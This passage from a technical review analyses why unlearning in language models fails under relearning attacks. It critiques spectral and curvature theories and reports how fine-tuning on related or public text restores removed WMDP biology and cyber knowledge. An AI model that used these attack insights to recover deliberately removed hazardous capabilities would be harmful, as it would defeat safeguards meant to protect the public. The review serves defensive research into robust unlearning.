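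These observations suggest how a fact could return when the attacker's data never mention it. Gradient ascent disrupts directions shared by most of the forget text, such as those that mark a sentence as about computer security. The information along the minor components that distinguishes one fact from another barely changes, but the later layers can't use it while the shared directions are disrupted. Fine-tuning on T repairs those directions, which makes the facts in V usable again. This explanation is consistent with the near-complete recovery of accuracy after gradient ascent.

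On this reading, though, the low recovery ratios of the minor components describe changes that were too small to matter. The model regained its accuracy without reversing them. We therefore can't tell from these measurements whether a large change along the minor components would also persist, or whether it would remove the fact. To find out, we need a method that makes such a change.

Xiao and colleagues checked the pattern in several ways, all on Llama-3.1-8B with the cyber questions. They repeated the measurements with NPO, RMU and MLP Breaking in place of gradient ascent. They also varied the size of the forget set. They first kept the unlearned and relearned models fixed and computed the components from 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the forget text, and the spectrum hardly changed. They then repeated the whole procedure, including unlearning and relearning, on each fraction. Finally, instead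 of training all the weights, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices whose rank limits how complex the change can be. They tested ranks of 8, 16, 32 and 64 with each of the four losses.

In every case, most of the change was in the dominant components, which also recovered most readily. The pattern evidently isn't specific to gradient ascent or to one way of training. The checks don't cover other models or subjects, and the smaller samples test the leading components better than the minor ones. A quarter of the cyber set is about 150 short sentences, which may well contain fewer than 4,096 tokens, the number of dimensions in the representation. If so, the sample has no variance in some directions and can't be used to rank them. Sondej and colleagues compute only the leading components for a similar reason, noting that estimates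 of the low-variance ones are poor.

The same pattern appears with Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), the earlier method that filters dominant components out of the unlearning update. This is a little awkward for the explanation, because CIR makes relearning much harder. On the cyber questions, Xiao and colleagues report a relearn accuracy of 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone and 37.2% with CIR added. Both versions concentrate their change in the dominant components and recover there, so we can't tell from the pattern alone whether a model will resist relearning. The degree of concentration might predict this, but checking would require comparing numbers across methods rather than the general shape of the curves.

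Xu and colleagues, whose work on repeated unlearning requests is discussed above, also examined models after a single request. The direction of the first component stayed almost the same, and relearning reversed the small shifts in the representations. But the unlearning was mild. Even at the highest learning rate they tried in this setting, gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy only from 78.9% to 58.2%.

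Xiao and colleagues keep the original model's components fixed when they calculate the change ratio. That is reasonable if unlearning moves representations along the old directions but leaves those directions in place, as Xu and colleagues found after mild unlearning. It is less clear that the directions stay in place in a badly damaged model. Fine-tuning can also change which directions are the leading ones. When Sondej and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, the 50 leading directions of the weight gradient overlapped by only about half with those of the unmodified model.

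*Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025), which looks for signs that a model has undergone unlearning, provides separate evidence that unlearning moves representations along the dominant direction. It compares original and unlearned models on 3,000 responses to MMLU questions. NPO produces a pronounced shift along the dominant direction of the last layer's normalized activations. RMU produces a subtler shift at particular layers, including the MLP output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. Because MMLU consists of general exam questions rather than forget-set text, the shift extends well beyond the subject being unlearned. But it doesn't show that representations moved less along the minor directions.

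### The effect of scale

Part of the concentration in dominant components comes from how the change ratio is calculated. If unlearning halves all three positions of the invented token from earlier (10, 3 and 1), they move by 5, 1.5 and 0.5, so their change ratios are 71%, 21% and 7%. The edit looks concentrated in the first component, although every component lost the same fraction of its value. If an edit instead added random noise of equal size in all directions, each of 4,096 components would account for about 0.02% of the movement on average.

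Xiao and colleagues' own mathematical analysis predicts that the typical movement along a component is proportional to $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of the representations along it. The movement divided by $\sigma_k$ is then about the same for every component, much as in the halving example. If this is right, unlearning changes minor components very little in absolute distance, but the change is not small relative to their spread.

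Either absolute movement or movement relative to a component's scale could be what matters. The MLP output is added to the residual stream, where a movement of 0.5 is small next to one of 8, which is a reason to use absolute distance. But a later layer may have learned to detect a faint signal. If the difference between 1948 and 1949 is a shift of 0.2 along some minor component, a movement of 0.5 along it is enough to confuse the two years. The change ratio can't show which measure is the relevant one. A plot of movement divided by $\sigma_k$ would at least show whether unlearning moves the dominant components more than their scale implies.

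The recovery ratio can be misleading along minor components, because it divides by the change that unlearning made, which can be very small there. Suppose unlearning moves a token from 1 to 0.99 along a minor component, and relearning then happens to move it by 0.05. The recovery ratio is 5 if the token ends at 1.04 and −5 if it ends at 0.94. A few tokens like this can dominate an average. Averaging the movements over tokens before dividing would reduce the problem, but movements in opposite directions would then cancel.

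The decline in recovery from dominant to minor components recurs across losses, forget-set sizes and LoRA ranks, so it is unlikely to result from a few small denominators. It could still result from the incidental drift that any fine-tuning causes. If unlearning and relearning each move a minor component at random, the second movement has no tendency to reverse the first, and average recovery will be low even if the component has nothing to do with the forgotten facts.

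The recovery ratio also doesn't match the held-out test. Xiao and colleagues collect representations from the whole forget set, and 80% of its facts belong to T, on which the attacker trains. The recovery curves therefore mostly describe text about facts that the attacker supplied. A separate curve for V would be closer to what retraining on T is meant to test. But the mixture makes low recovery in the minor components somewhat more notable, since direct training on most of the facts did not restore those components to their original values.

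### Where weight updates fall

Sondej and colleagues approach the question from the weights. A weight matrix multiplies an MLP's input vector, so the part of an update $\Delta W$ that acts on inputs along component $\mathbf{v}_k$ is $\Delta W\mathbf{v}_k$. They found the principal components of MLP inputs on forget-set text and computed how much of an update falls on the leading ones:

$$\text{norm fraction}=\frac{\|\Delta W V_k\|_F^2}{\|\Delta W V\|_F^2}.$$

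The columns of $V$ are all the analysed components, the columns of $V_k$ are the first $k$ of these, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

The simulated attacker fine-tuned a model for 50 steps on forget-set data. In layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, with the biology questions, 34% of the attacker's analysed update fell on the first 50 components. The share was 33% to 41% for four existing unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect, the paper's own method, which damps the leading directions before it updates the weights. On Qwen3.5-9B, the share was 50% to 62% for the attacker and the existing methods, and about 4% for RepSelect.

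The denominator includes only the analysed components, so 34% is not a share of the whole update. In the tables for other models, Sondej and colleagues analyse 400 components. As a baseline, an update spread evenly over 400 components would put 12.5% on the first 50. Concentration also varies with depth. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the attacker's share was 16.5% in the first layer, not far above an even spread, and 26.6% in layer 9. On Qwen3-8B, the existing methods put between 28% and 36% on the leading components in the first layer but 74% to 84% in the last.

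The weight gradient is the product of the MLP's input and the gradient at its output, summed over tokens. Directions in which the inputs are large therefore tend to receive large updates, whatever the training is for. According to Sondej and colleagues' variance figures for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first 50 components hold at least half of the forget-set variance within the first 400. The shares of 34% for the attacker and 33% to 41% for the unlearning methods are not especially concentrated by comparison. Much of the overlap between attack and unlearning probably arises because both take gradient steps on similar text.

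That would easily explain the overlap, but the overlap would still matter because an attacker who fine-tunes must also follow gradients. Overlap is weaker evidence than reversal, though. Two updates can point in unrelated directions within fifty dimensions, and the norm fraction is the same whether the attacker's update undoes the unlearning, reinforces it or does neither. The recovery ratio measures reversal directly, but in representations rather than weights.

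### What the components seem to encode

Both research groups think that dominant components carry what many texts have in common. Xiao and colleagues describe them as encoding topics and regularities of syntax, and the minor components as encoding structure peculiar to individual samples. Sondej and colleagues go further and call the low-variance directions specific to the forget set. They compared how much of the variance of forget-set and retain-set text falls on successive groups of forget-set components. These are their results for layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B on the biology questions:

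| Components | Share of forget-set variance (%) | Share of retain-set variance (%) | Forget-to-retain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.29 | 4.52 | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.35 | 3.57 | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 13.98 | 6.33 | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.22 | 9.82 | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.03 | 3.60 | 1.4 |

This spectrum is much flatter than the one in Xiao and colleagues' first observation, where the first few components held an overwhelming majority of the variance. Here the first ten components hold 19% of the forget-set variance and the first 400 hold 65%. The difference may come from the choice of vectors, or from using a single layer instead of an average over 32. Either way, how sharply dominant and minor components differ depends on where in the model one measures them.

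The table supports the claim that the leading components are shared. The first ten hold 4.5% of the retain-set variance, compared with about 0.24% for any ten directions if that variance were spread evenly over 4,096. The leading components also hold much of the variance on ordinary text. In layer 9 of Llama-3.2-3B, the first ten hold 27.7% of the forget-set variance, 14.7% of the retain-set variance and 11.5% of the variance on Wikipedia text.

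Sondej and colleagues also state that the first 50 components account for 36.4% of the retain-set variance on Llama. That can't be a share of the total variance, because the first 100 components account for only 14.4% in their own table. It may be a share of the variance within the first 400 components, which would be about 36%. But the same calculation for Qwen3.5-9B gives about 41%, while the paper reports 30.5%, so it remains unclear what the 36.4% is a share of.

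To find out what individual components represent, Sondej and colleagues passed them through the model's final matrix, which turns a representation into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In Llama-3.2-3B, high-variance components from the biology task gave high scores to words such as "virus", "protein" and "outbreaks", or to very common words such as "the" and "in". The low-variance components gave high scores to fragments with no apparent theme. The researchers rightly treat the lack of a theme as uninformative, because a direction can have a meaning that no single word expresses.

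They also listed the forget-set sentences that lie furthest along selected components. In Llama-3.2-3B, the top sentences for the first component cover broad themes, such as the frequency of biological attacks. Those for component 399 are narrower, and two of them concern a genetic technique for a particular strain of rotavirus. The contrast is less convincing in Qwen3-8B, where one of the top sentences for component 399 says that the microbe behind whooping cough is a bacterium, a fact any biology text might mention. The top sentences for the second component, meanwhile, give specialized details of how certain viruses attach to cells. With three sentences for each of four components, it is hard to conclude much either way.

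The ratio of forget-set to retain-set variance falls from 4.3 to 1.4 towards the bottom of the table, and from 3.6 to 1.3 on Qwen3.5-9B. This is evidence against the stronger claim that minor components are specific to the forget set, because if they were, the ratio should rise. When Sondej and colleagues repeated the analysis on the attention modules with directions taken from the weight gradient, the ratio fell from 2.3 to 1.0, so the lowest group varied no more on forget-set text than on retain-set text.

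Another measurement in the same paper supports this. The researchers compared how strongly forget-set and retain-set sequences activate each component at the last token, in four layers of three models, for both biology and cyber text. In all 24 cases, forget-set text activated the ten highest-variance components more strongly than retain-set text did, with ratios of 1.06 to 2.20, and the ten lowest-variance components less strongly, with ratios of 0.33 to 0.88. The high-variance components also lie much closer to the line from the average retain-set representation to the average forget-set one.

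The dominant components are shared with other text, but they are also where forget-set text differs most from it. Both kinds of text vary little along the minor components. Each of the first ten components holds about 0.45% of the retain-set variance on average, and each of the last hundred in the table holds about 0.04%. An edit confined to the minor components should therefore disturb ordinary text less, even if those components aren't specific to anything.

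A particular fact could still depend on minor components. Moving one sentence's representation slightly along one of them may distinguish two dates while adding almost nothing to the variance of a whole dataset. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) gives some idea of how small such structure might be. It computes principal components from retain-set and Wikipedia text in a late layer of a Qwen model, then removes the first three from the representations of forget-set text. What remains has about 329 times less energy, or squared size, than the background structure. According to the paper, this figure measures only the part left after the removal, not everything the model represents about the forget set. The figure also doesn't show that this part holds the facts themselves.

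*Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) takes the opposite view of weak directions and recommends suppressing them during unlearning. It analyses the gradient of the unlearning loss, whose singular values measure how strongly the gradient acts along each direction. For each direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ it compares the forget-set gradient $G_f$ with the retain-set gradient $G_r$:

$$a(\mathbf{v}_i)=\frac{\langle G_f\mathbf{v}_i,\,G_r\mathbf{v}_i\rangle}{\|G_f\mathbf{v}_i\|_2\,\|G_r\mathbf{v}_i\|_2}.$$

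This is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients' effects along that direction. The paper argues that, under an assumption about how the two spectra differ, forgetting and retention are more likely to conflict strongly along weak directions. An update along those directions would then do more damage to retained knowledge for the same amount of forgetting.

The disagreement is partly about what "weak" means. When a gradient combines forget and retain terms, a direction can be weak because the two terms nearly cancel, even if representations vary widely along it. The aims also differ, because this argument concerns the trade-off between forgetting and damage before any attack. Strong directions might produce the most forgetting at first but the least that lasts. Sondej and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3.5-9B when they unlearned harmful answers about animal abuse. Updates confined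 to higher-variance directions seemed to suppress the answers more at first, but the relearning attack reversed more of the effect.

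## The spectral argument, premise by premise

Unlearning mostly changes dominant components, and relearning mostly reverses those changes. Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns from the spectrum of the representations. If the derivation is sound, a change confined to the minor components should survive a relearning attack. Their unlearning method is designed to produce such a change.

The argument has four premises:

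1. **Linearity.** Unlearning and relearning change the weights so little that each representation responds in proportion to the change.
2. **A uniform kernel.** A training step on one token moves the representation of every other token by about the same amount in the same direction.
3. **Inherited spectrum.** The gradient of the unlearning loss, taken with respect to the representation, varies most along the directions in which the representations themselves vary most.
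4. **Shared directions.** The attacker's data vary along the same dominant directions as the forget set.

### The two theorems

Write $\mathbf{J}(x)$ for the matrix of derivatives of token $x$'s representation with respect to the weights, and $\mathbf{g}(x)$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to that representation. A training step on $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\mathbf{J}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}(x)$. By the first premise, the representation of another token $x'$ then moves by

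$$\Delta\mathbf{h}(x')=-\eta\,\mathbf{J}(x')\mathbf{J}(x)^\top\mathbf{g}(x)=-\eta\,\mathbf{K}(x',x)\,\mathbf{g}(x).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ is the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one input affects the model's response to another. The second premise replaces it with $\kappa\mathbf{I}$, a constant times the identity matrix, so the movement becomes $-\eta\kappa\,\mathbf{g}(x)$.

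The third premise, which Xiao and colleagues state as Lemma 1, makes the average squared gradient along component $k$ roughly proportional to the variance $\sigma_k^2$. If the steps use independent samples and the gradients average to zero, the squared movements add up over $T$ steps, as in a random walk. This gives Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle\mathbf{h}_u-\mathbf{h}_o,\mathbf{v}_k\rangle^2\big]\;\propto\;T\sigma_k^2+\text{a small noise term}.$$

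Here $\mathbf{h}_o$ and $\mathbf{h}_u$ are the representations before and after unlearning. If two components have variances of 50 and 12.5, the first component's squared movement is four times the second's, and its typical distance is twice the second's.

Theorem 2 concerns the attack. After $T_r$ steps of relearning,

$$\text{recovery ratio}_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2T_r},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that includes the learning rate. With $c=1$, a hundredfold difference in variance has these effects:

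| Variance | Recovery after 5 steps | Steps to 90% recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 230 |

An attacker who stops after five steps restores the dominant component and leaves the minor one nearly untouched. The formula also predicts that doubling the length of the attack will roughly double the recovery along a minor component, as long as that recovery is still small. Measuring the recovery ratio at several points during an attack would test this.

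### Slow recovery and permanent removal

Under Theorem 2, the minor component can still recover. It needs 230 steps instead of 2.3, but an attacker with the weights can run that many. The attacker can also speed up recovery by raising the learning rate, until training along the dominant components becomes unstable. Optimizers such as Adam weaken that limit because they rescale each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients.

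Xiao and colleagues recognize the gap and add a signal-to-noise argument. They split a token's position along component $k$ into a part shared by all text in the same context, such as a topic or document, and a part peculiar to the token. Let $\rho_k$ be the shared part's fraction of the variance. When an attacker averages gradients over a batch of $B$ samples, the shared parts add up and the peculiar parts tend to cancel, so

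$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}}\sim\frac{\sigma_k\sqrt{\rho_k}}{\sigma_k\sqrt{(1-\rho_k)/B}}=\sqrt{\frac{B\rho_k}{1-\rho_k}}.$$

With a batch of 32, the ratio is about 17 if $\rho_k=0.9$ and about 0.57 if $\rho_k=0.01$. They assume $\rho_k$ is near 1 for dominant components and near 0 for minor ones, and conclude that no amount of fine-tuning on related data can reliably restore the minor components for held-out facts.

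The variance cancels out of this formula, so low variance alone does not make a component resist recovery. A component resists recovery here because its variation is specific to each sample. The conclusion therefore depends entirely on the values of $\rho_k$, which the researchers infer from what they think the components encode. They could estimate these values from their own data by comparing the variance between WMDP questions with the variance among the three sentences for each question.

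The phrase "no amount" is also too strong unless $\rho_k$ is exactly zero. An attacker sees many batches, and the noise averages out across them as well. The attacker's part of the cyber forget set has about 487 sentences. If they all shared one context and $\rho_k$ were 0.01, the ratio over the whole set would be 2.2, which is a usable signal.

A more serious problem is that the attacker may only need to reverse what unlearning did to each token, not reconstruct the token's original position. Suppose unlearning moved every token by 0.5 along some minor component. Fine-tuning on T could teach the model to subtract 0.5, which would also restore the tokens in V, however idiosyncratic their original positions were. The signal-to-noise argument works only if unlearning moved different tokens in unrelated ways, but the second premise implies that the movements were related.

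### How linear the training is

Xiao and colleagues list the linear approximation among the limitations of their work. They defend it by arguing that fragile unlearning uses modest steps, because larger ones would ruin the model's performance on retain data. Their own results don't fit this very well. In the experiments on cyber questions, gradient ascent and NPO, two of the methods whose fragility the theory should explain, raised WikiText loss by 50% or more. MLP Breaking with CIR, a much more robust combination, raised it by only 0.1%. The approximation is therefore probably more accurate for robust methods than for the fragile ones the theory is meant to explain.

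The derivation also evaluates the loss gradient at the original model and keeps it fixed, although the gradient changes during unlearning. For gradient ascent, the gradient is proportional to the model's prediction error. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the error on that token is 0.1. Once unlearning lowers the probability to 0.01, the error is 0.99, about ten times as large. MLP Breaking's gradient instead falls to zero when the new output becomes perpendicular to the old one.

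*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a related kernel analysis, offers an explanation of why fine-tuning on harmless, loosely related text can revive forgotten knowledge. It limits this explanation to knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning, because the kernel description doesn't capture pretraining. That would exclude WMDP and Years. The restriction is less serious for Xiao and colleagues, because they take the spectrum from pretraining as given and linearize only the two later stages.

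### Whether an identity kernel can produce different rates

Taken literally, the second premise implies that unlearning moves every token's representation by the same vector, including tokens in the retain set, so unlearning could not affect the forget set selectively. The differences between representations would not change either. If the representations of two years were 0.2 apart along some component before unlearning, they would still be 0.2 apart afterwards, and a later layer would only have to adjust for the common shift to distinguish them again.

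More importantly for Theorem 2, all directions recover at the same rate under an identity kernel. If an attacker minimizes half the squared distance between the current representation and the original, the gradient is the remaining displacement, and each step removes a fraction $\eta\kappa$ of it in every direction. With $\eta\kappa=0.5$, one step halves a displacement of 8 along a dominant component to 4 and a displacement of 0.5 along a minor one to 0.25.

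The proof of Theorem 2 derives its unequal rates differently. It gives an argument that the attacker's squared gradients are proportional to $\sigma_k^2$ on average, and goes directly from there to the claim that the representation returns exponentially at a rate of $c\,\sigma_k^2$. But the average squared gradient measures the size of the steps, while exponential return requires the average step to be proportional to the remaining distance. The constant of proportionality comes from the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the representation moves.

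By a standard result, the average curvature of the usual language-modelling loss equals its average squared gradient when the model's predicted probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token. If that condition held, the third premise would give curvature proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, and Theorem 2 would follow even with an identity kernel. But the attack starts from a model that has just been trained to mispredict the forget set, which is where the condition is least likely to hold.

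The idea that gradient descent learns some directions faster than others is much older than this work. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, the source that Xiao and colleagues cite for the kernel, studied networks whose layers become infinitely wide. They proved that in this limit the kernel stays constant during training. For a squared-error loss, the network's output $f_t$ then approaches its target $f^*$ according to

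$$f_t=f^*+e^{-t\Pi}(f_0-f^*),$$

where the operator $\Pi$ applies the kernel across the training data. The error along its $i$-th principal component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda_it}$, where $\lambda_i$ is the corresponding eigenvalue, so the largest components converge first. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) restates the result under its common name, spectral bias.

This has the same form as Theorem 2, but a component in Jacot and colleagues' result is a pattern across training examples, whereas $\mathbf{v}_k$ is a direction inside a representation. Their limiting kernel is an identity matrix over the outputs, multiplied by a number that depends on both inputs. All the differences in speed come from that number, and the second premise replaces it with a constant. Their theorem also keeps the number of outputs fixed while the hidden layers grow, so it doesn't directly cover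 a hidden representation thousands of numbers wide.

The rates can be derived for a single weight matrix. Let $\mathbf{h}=W\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the input to the matrix. A training step on $\mathbf{a}$ moves the output for another input $\mathbf{a}'$ by $-\eta\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}'\rangle\,\mathbf{g}$, so the kernel is $\langle\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}'\rangle\,\mathbf{I}$. Suppose unlearning has changed the matrix by $\Delta W$, and an attacker minimizes half the average squared length of $\Delta W\mathbf{a}$, the resulting error in the output. Each step multiplies the part of $\Delta W$ that acts on input direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ by $1-\eta p_i$, where $p_i$ is the mean squared size of the inputs along that direction. If $p_i$ is 1 for one direction and 0.01 for another, five steps with $\eta=0.5$ reverse 97% of the change along the first direction and 2.5% of the change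 along the second.

So a spectral effect exists, but it depends on the spectrum of the matrix's inputs. In the proof, $\mathbf{h}$ is an "input-side activation", but Xiao and colleagues' main measurements use MLP outputs. The older theory fits Sondej and colleagues' analysis more naturally, because that analysis uses MLP inputs.

### Whether loss gradients inherit the spectrum

Lemma 1 covers four losses, and its argument is weakest for RMU, which pulls every forget-set representation towards one fixed target. For a squared-distance loss, the gradient is $\mathbf{g}=\mathbf{h}_o-\mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{t}$ is the target. If the representations are centred, the average of $\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top$ is their covariance plus $\mathbf{t}\mathbf{t}^\top$. The lemma requires this second term to be noise, much smaller than the largest variance, $\sigma_1^2$.

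The size of this term is the squared length of the target. Dang and colleagues found that RMU works well only when the target is at least as long as the representations. The mean squared length of the representations is at least their total variance, which is at least $\sigma_1^2$. When the target is long enough for RMU to work well, this term is therefore too large to leave out of the lemma.

This does not immediately rule out the prediction for the dominant components. A target in a random direction spreads its squared length over all 4,096 components. If that squared length equals the total variance, each component gets about 0.024% of it on average. This adds little to a dominant component with 10% of the variance, but it is more than the entire variance of a minor component with 0.01%.

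The target also pulls the same way at every step, so its squared contribution after $T$ steps is proportional to $T^2$, while that of the random walk in Theorem 1 is proportional to $T$. In this example, the target's contribution exceeds the random walk's even for the 10% component after about 410 steps. Xiao and colleagues found that RMU's changes were concentrated in the dominant components, but the fixed gradients in this derivation can't fully explain this.

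A more general problem is that the derivation models only the random variation in the steps and neglects the average gradient $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$. Under the first two premises, a small training step lowers the loss by $\eta\kappa\|\bar{\mathbf{g}}\|^2$ on average. If $\bar{\mathbf{g}}$ were zero, as the random walk requires, unlearning would make no progress on average.

MLP Breaking fits the lemma better than the proof suggests. The proof gives it a "noise target", but the loss has no target. At the start, the loss's gradient is the old output divided by that output's squared length. The gradient therefore points along the old output and should share much of its spectrum, apart from the effects of the division and of the average vector.

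For gradient ascent and NPO, the gradient reaches the representation through all the later layers. Xiao and colleagues approximate the combined effect of these layers by a linear map $\mathbf{A}$, which turns the covariance $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ into $\mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{A}^\top$. Their argument requires $\mathbf{A}$ to leave the dominant directions roughly in place. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that this would tend to hold for a well-trained model, since the model could not otherwise have achieved a low loss using only those directions.

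They offer a fallback inequality that keeps the leading eigenvalues of $\mathbf{A}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}\mathbf{A}^\top$ large even if $\mathbf{A}$ mixes the directions. It limits the sizes of the eigenvalues but not the directions of their eigenvectors. For example, if a representation has variances of 50 and 12.5 along two components and $\mathbf{A}$ is a quarter turn, the eigenvalues are still 50 and 12.5, so the inequality holds. But the eigenvector for the larger one now lies along the minor component, so Theorem 1 would fail completely.

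Weight gradients provide only a weak test of Lemma 1. On Llama-3.1-8B with the biology questions, Sondej and colleagues found that the 50 leading input directions of the weight gradient overlapped by 65% with the 50 leading principal components of the MLP's inputs. Substantial overlap is expected because the weight gradient contains the inputs as a factor. A direct test of Lemma 1 would compare the gradients at the MLP's output with the principal components of that same output.

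### What the attacker's data share

The fourth premise is the safest for the dominant components. In RTT, the attacker's data are a random part of the forget set, and the leading part of the spectrum hardly differs between the whole set and a sample of it. But Theorem 2 also requires the attacker's variances to be similar along the minor components. This is less certain if those components encode details of individual samples, because the details in T would differ from those in V.

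Sondej and colleagues use a stronger version of the premise in an argument of their own. Let $G$ be the weight gradient on the forget set, with singular values $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$, which measure its strength along successive directions. Suppose the defender's update avoids the first $k$ input directions, and the attacker's whole update is a multiple of $G$. Then the fraction of the attacker's squared update that falls in the defender's subspace is

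$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}s_i^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If two directions had squared strengths of 50 and 12.5, avoiding the first would leave an overlap of 20%. This argument requires no kernel or decay rates, but it relies on the strong assumption that the attacker takes a single gradient step on data with matching statistics. A real attack takes many steps, and the gradient changes along the way.

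The overlap also isn't necessarily small. In the weight-gradient basis, 32% of the simulated attacker's analysed update lay in the first 50 directions, so at least 68% lay elsewhere. RepSelect damps 512 directions by default, which should leave less of the update outside the damped directions, but the measurements don't extend to 512.

Sondej and colleagues also claim that a LoRA attack of rank $k$ or less has no overlap, because training tends to align the adapter with the highest-variance directions. But this tendency doesn't guarantee complete alignment. In Llama-3.2-3B, their table shows only 13% to 16% of a LoRA adapter's analysed update on the first 50 principal components, barely more than the 12.5% that an even spread over 400 would give.

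### The curvature account of CIR

Xiao and colleagues give a second derivation to explain why CIR works, and it avoids several of these problems. It starts from a single weight matrix. An ordinary unlearning step changes the matrix by $-\eta\,\mathbf{g}\mathbf{a}^\top$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the input and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient at the output. CIR filters common directions out of both vectors first:

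$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\mathbf{g})(P_a\mathbf{a})^\top.$$

$P_a$ and $P_g$ are projections that remove the leading input and gradient directions. To find out how quickly an attack would reverse this change, the researchers approximate the curvature of the attacker's loss by a product of two factors, one from the inputs and one from the output gradients. A weight change that links input direction $i$ to output direction $j$ then has curvature $\lambda_{ij}=p_iq_j$, where $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the mean squared input and gradient along those directions. In a quadratic model of the loss, ordinary gradient descent shrinks the displacement $e_{ij}$ by the same factor at each step:

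$$e_{ij}(T_r)=(1-\eta\lambda_{ij})^{T_r}\,e_{ij}(0).$$

Suppose a strong direction has a mean square of 1 and a weak one 0.1, for both inputs and gradients. With a learning rate of 0.5, ten steps of relearning have these effects:

| Input direction | Gradient direction | Curvature | Unlearning left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 1 | 0.1% |
| Strong | Weak | 0.1 | 60% |
| Weak | Strong | 0.1 | 60% |
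| Weak | Weak | 0.01 | 95% |

Filtering both sides protects the change far better than filtering one. Sondej and colleagues likewise found that their method worked consistently better when it damped both inputs and output gradients than when it damped only one.

Unlike Theorem 2, this derivation soundly explains why the rates are unequal. It doesn't need to assume a uniform kernel or a negligible RMU target. It also uses mean squares without subtracting the average, so a large average input counts as a strong direction. This gives some theoretical support for removing the average vector along with the dominant components.

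The argument needs other assumptions instead. The original weights must be a minimum of the attacker's loss, yet relearning can raise accuracy above the original model's. Each layer must behave independently of the others, and the attacker must use plain gradient descent. The directions CIR removes must match the leading ones in the attacker's data, and the curvature must stay fixed during the attack. Fixed curvature looks doubtful, since even brief LoRA training changes many of the leading gradient directions.

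The quantity that Xiao and colleagues measured, the variance of the MLP's output, also doesn't appear in this account's $p_iq_j$. To conclude that changes along low-variance outputs are hard to reverse, one still has to assume that the attacker's gradients are small along those outputs, so the argument again depends on Lemma 1.

A more general version of the same calculation appears in Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*. They study knowledge-graph embeddings, much simpler models that store a vector for each entity and relation and use them to score facts. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change that unlearning made to the weights, what remains after $T$ linearized steps of further training is

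$$(\mathbf{I}-\eta\,\Phi^\top\Phi)^T\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

where each row of $\Phi$ is the gradient of one training fact's score. The rates come from the data in the later training, and any part of the change that does not affect those facts' scores survives completely. Fazel and colleagues regard methods that confine unlearning to slowly restored directions as a cruder version of this filter. Such methods use a sharp cut-off, and they estimate the directions from forget or retain data in place of the data on which the later training will run.

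Fazel and colleagues built an unlearning method on this calculation. In one comparison, later training raised the forgotten facts' ranking score more in the unlearned models than in a model retrained without those facts. The difference was 0.025 when unlearning had ignored the later training and 0.011 when it had anticipated that training. The linear theory is evidently useful in these small models. Even there, Fazel and colleagues use it to rank facts by how much they will recover, not to predict the amounts, and their analysis leaves out the effects of Adam.

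### Whether knowledge can return by another path

All these derivations measure how far an attack reverses the change that unlearning made. But an attacker only wants the answers, and a network with 32 layers may have several ways to produce them. Fine-tuning can move a displaced representation back, but it can also train a later layer to use the displaced version. In the second case, the recovery ratio would stay low while accuracy rises.

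The measurements on CIR suggest that something like this happens in the weights. According to the curvature account, relearning should reverse CIR's weight changes only slowly. But when Xiao and colleagues attacked models unlearned with CIR, the MLP outputs still returned most easily along their dominant components. If the account is right, the attack must have moved those outputs back without undoing the weight changes that displaced them, perhaps by changing earlier layers or by using other input directions of the same matrix.

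The overlap argument leaves the same possibility open, because an attacker's update outside the defender's subspace can still alter what the model does, even though it can't cancel the defender's change directly. In Sondej and colleagues' experiments on the biology questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave the tokens of the right answers an average probability of 2.0% after RepSelect. An attack confined to low-variance directions, where RepSelect makes its changes, raised this to 2.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning in all directions raised it to 3.8%. The extra recovery probably came through directions that RepSelect had left largely unchanged. Even so, 3.8% is far below the 16.8% that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning.

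## Other explanations of relearning

According to the spectral account, fine-tuning reverses unlearning because both mostly act on the same dominant components. Other researchers attribute relearning to the wording of the attacker's data, to the shape of the loss around the unlearned weights, or to neurons that suppress an answer still stored in the model. Attackers can also recover forgotten material with text from outside the forget set, so any explanation has to cover more than retraining on T.

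### Recovery from public text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, unlearned the WMDP biology and cyber material from Zephyr-7B-β. For the relearning attack, they picked 15 questions, found public articles related to each, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background. They made sure no paragraph directly answered a test question. They asked the model 70 WMDP questions without the answer options, and another language model graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model scored 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.27, and fine-tuning on the background paragraphs raised it to 6.2. Models unlearned with four other methods scored between 4.97 and 6.14 after fine-tuning.

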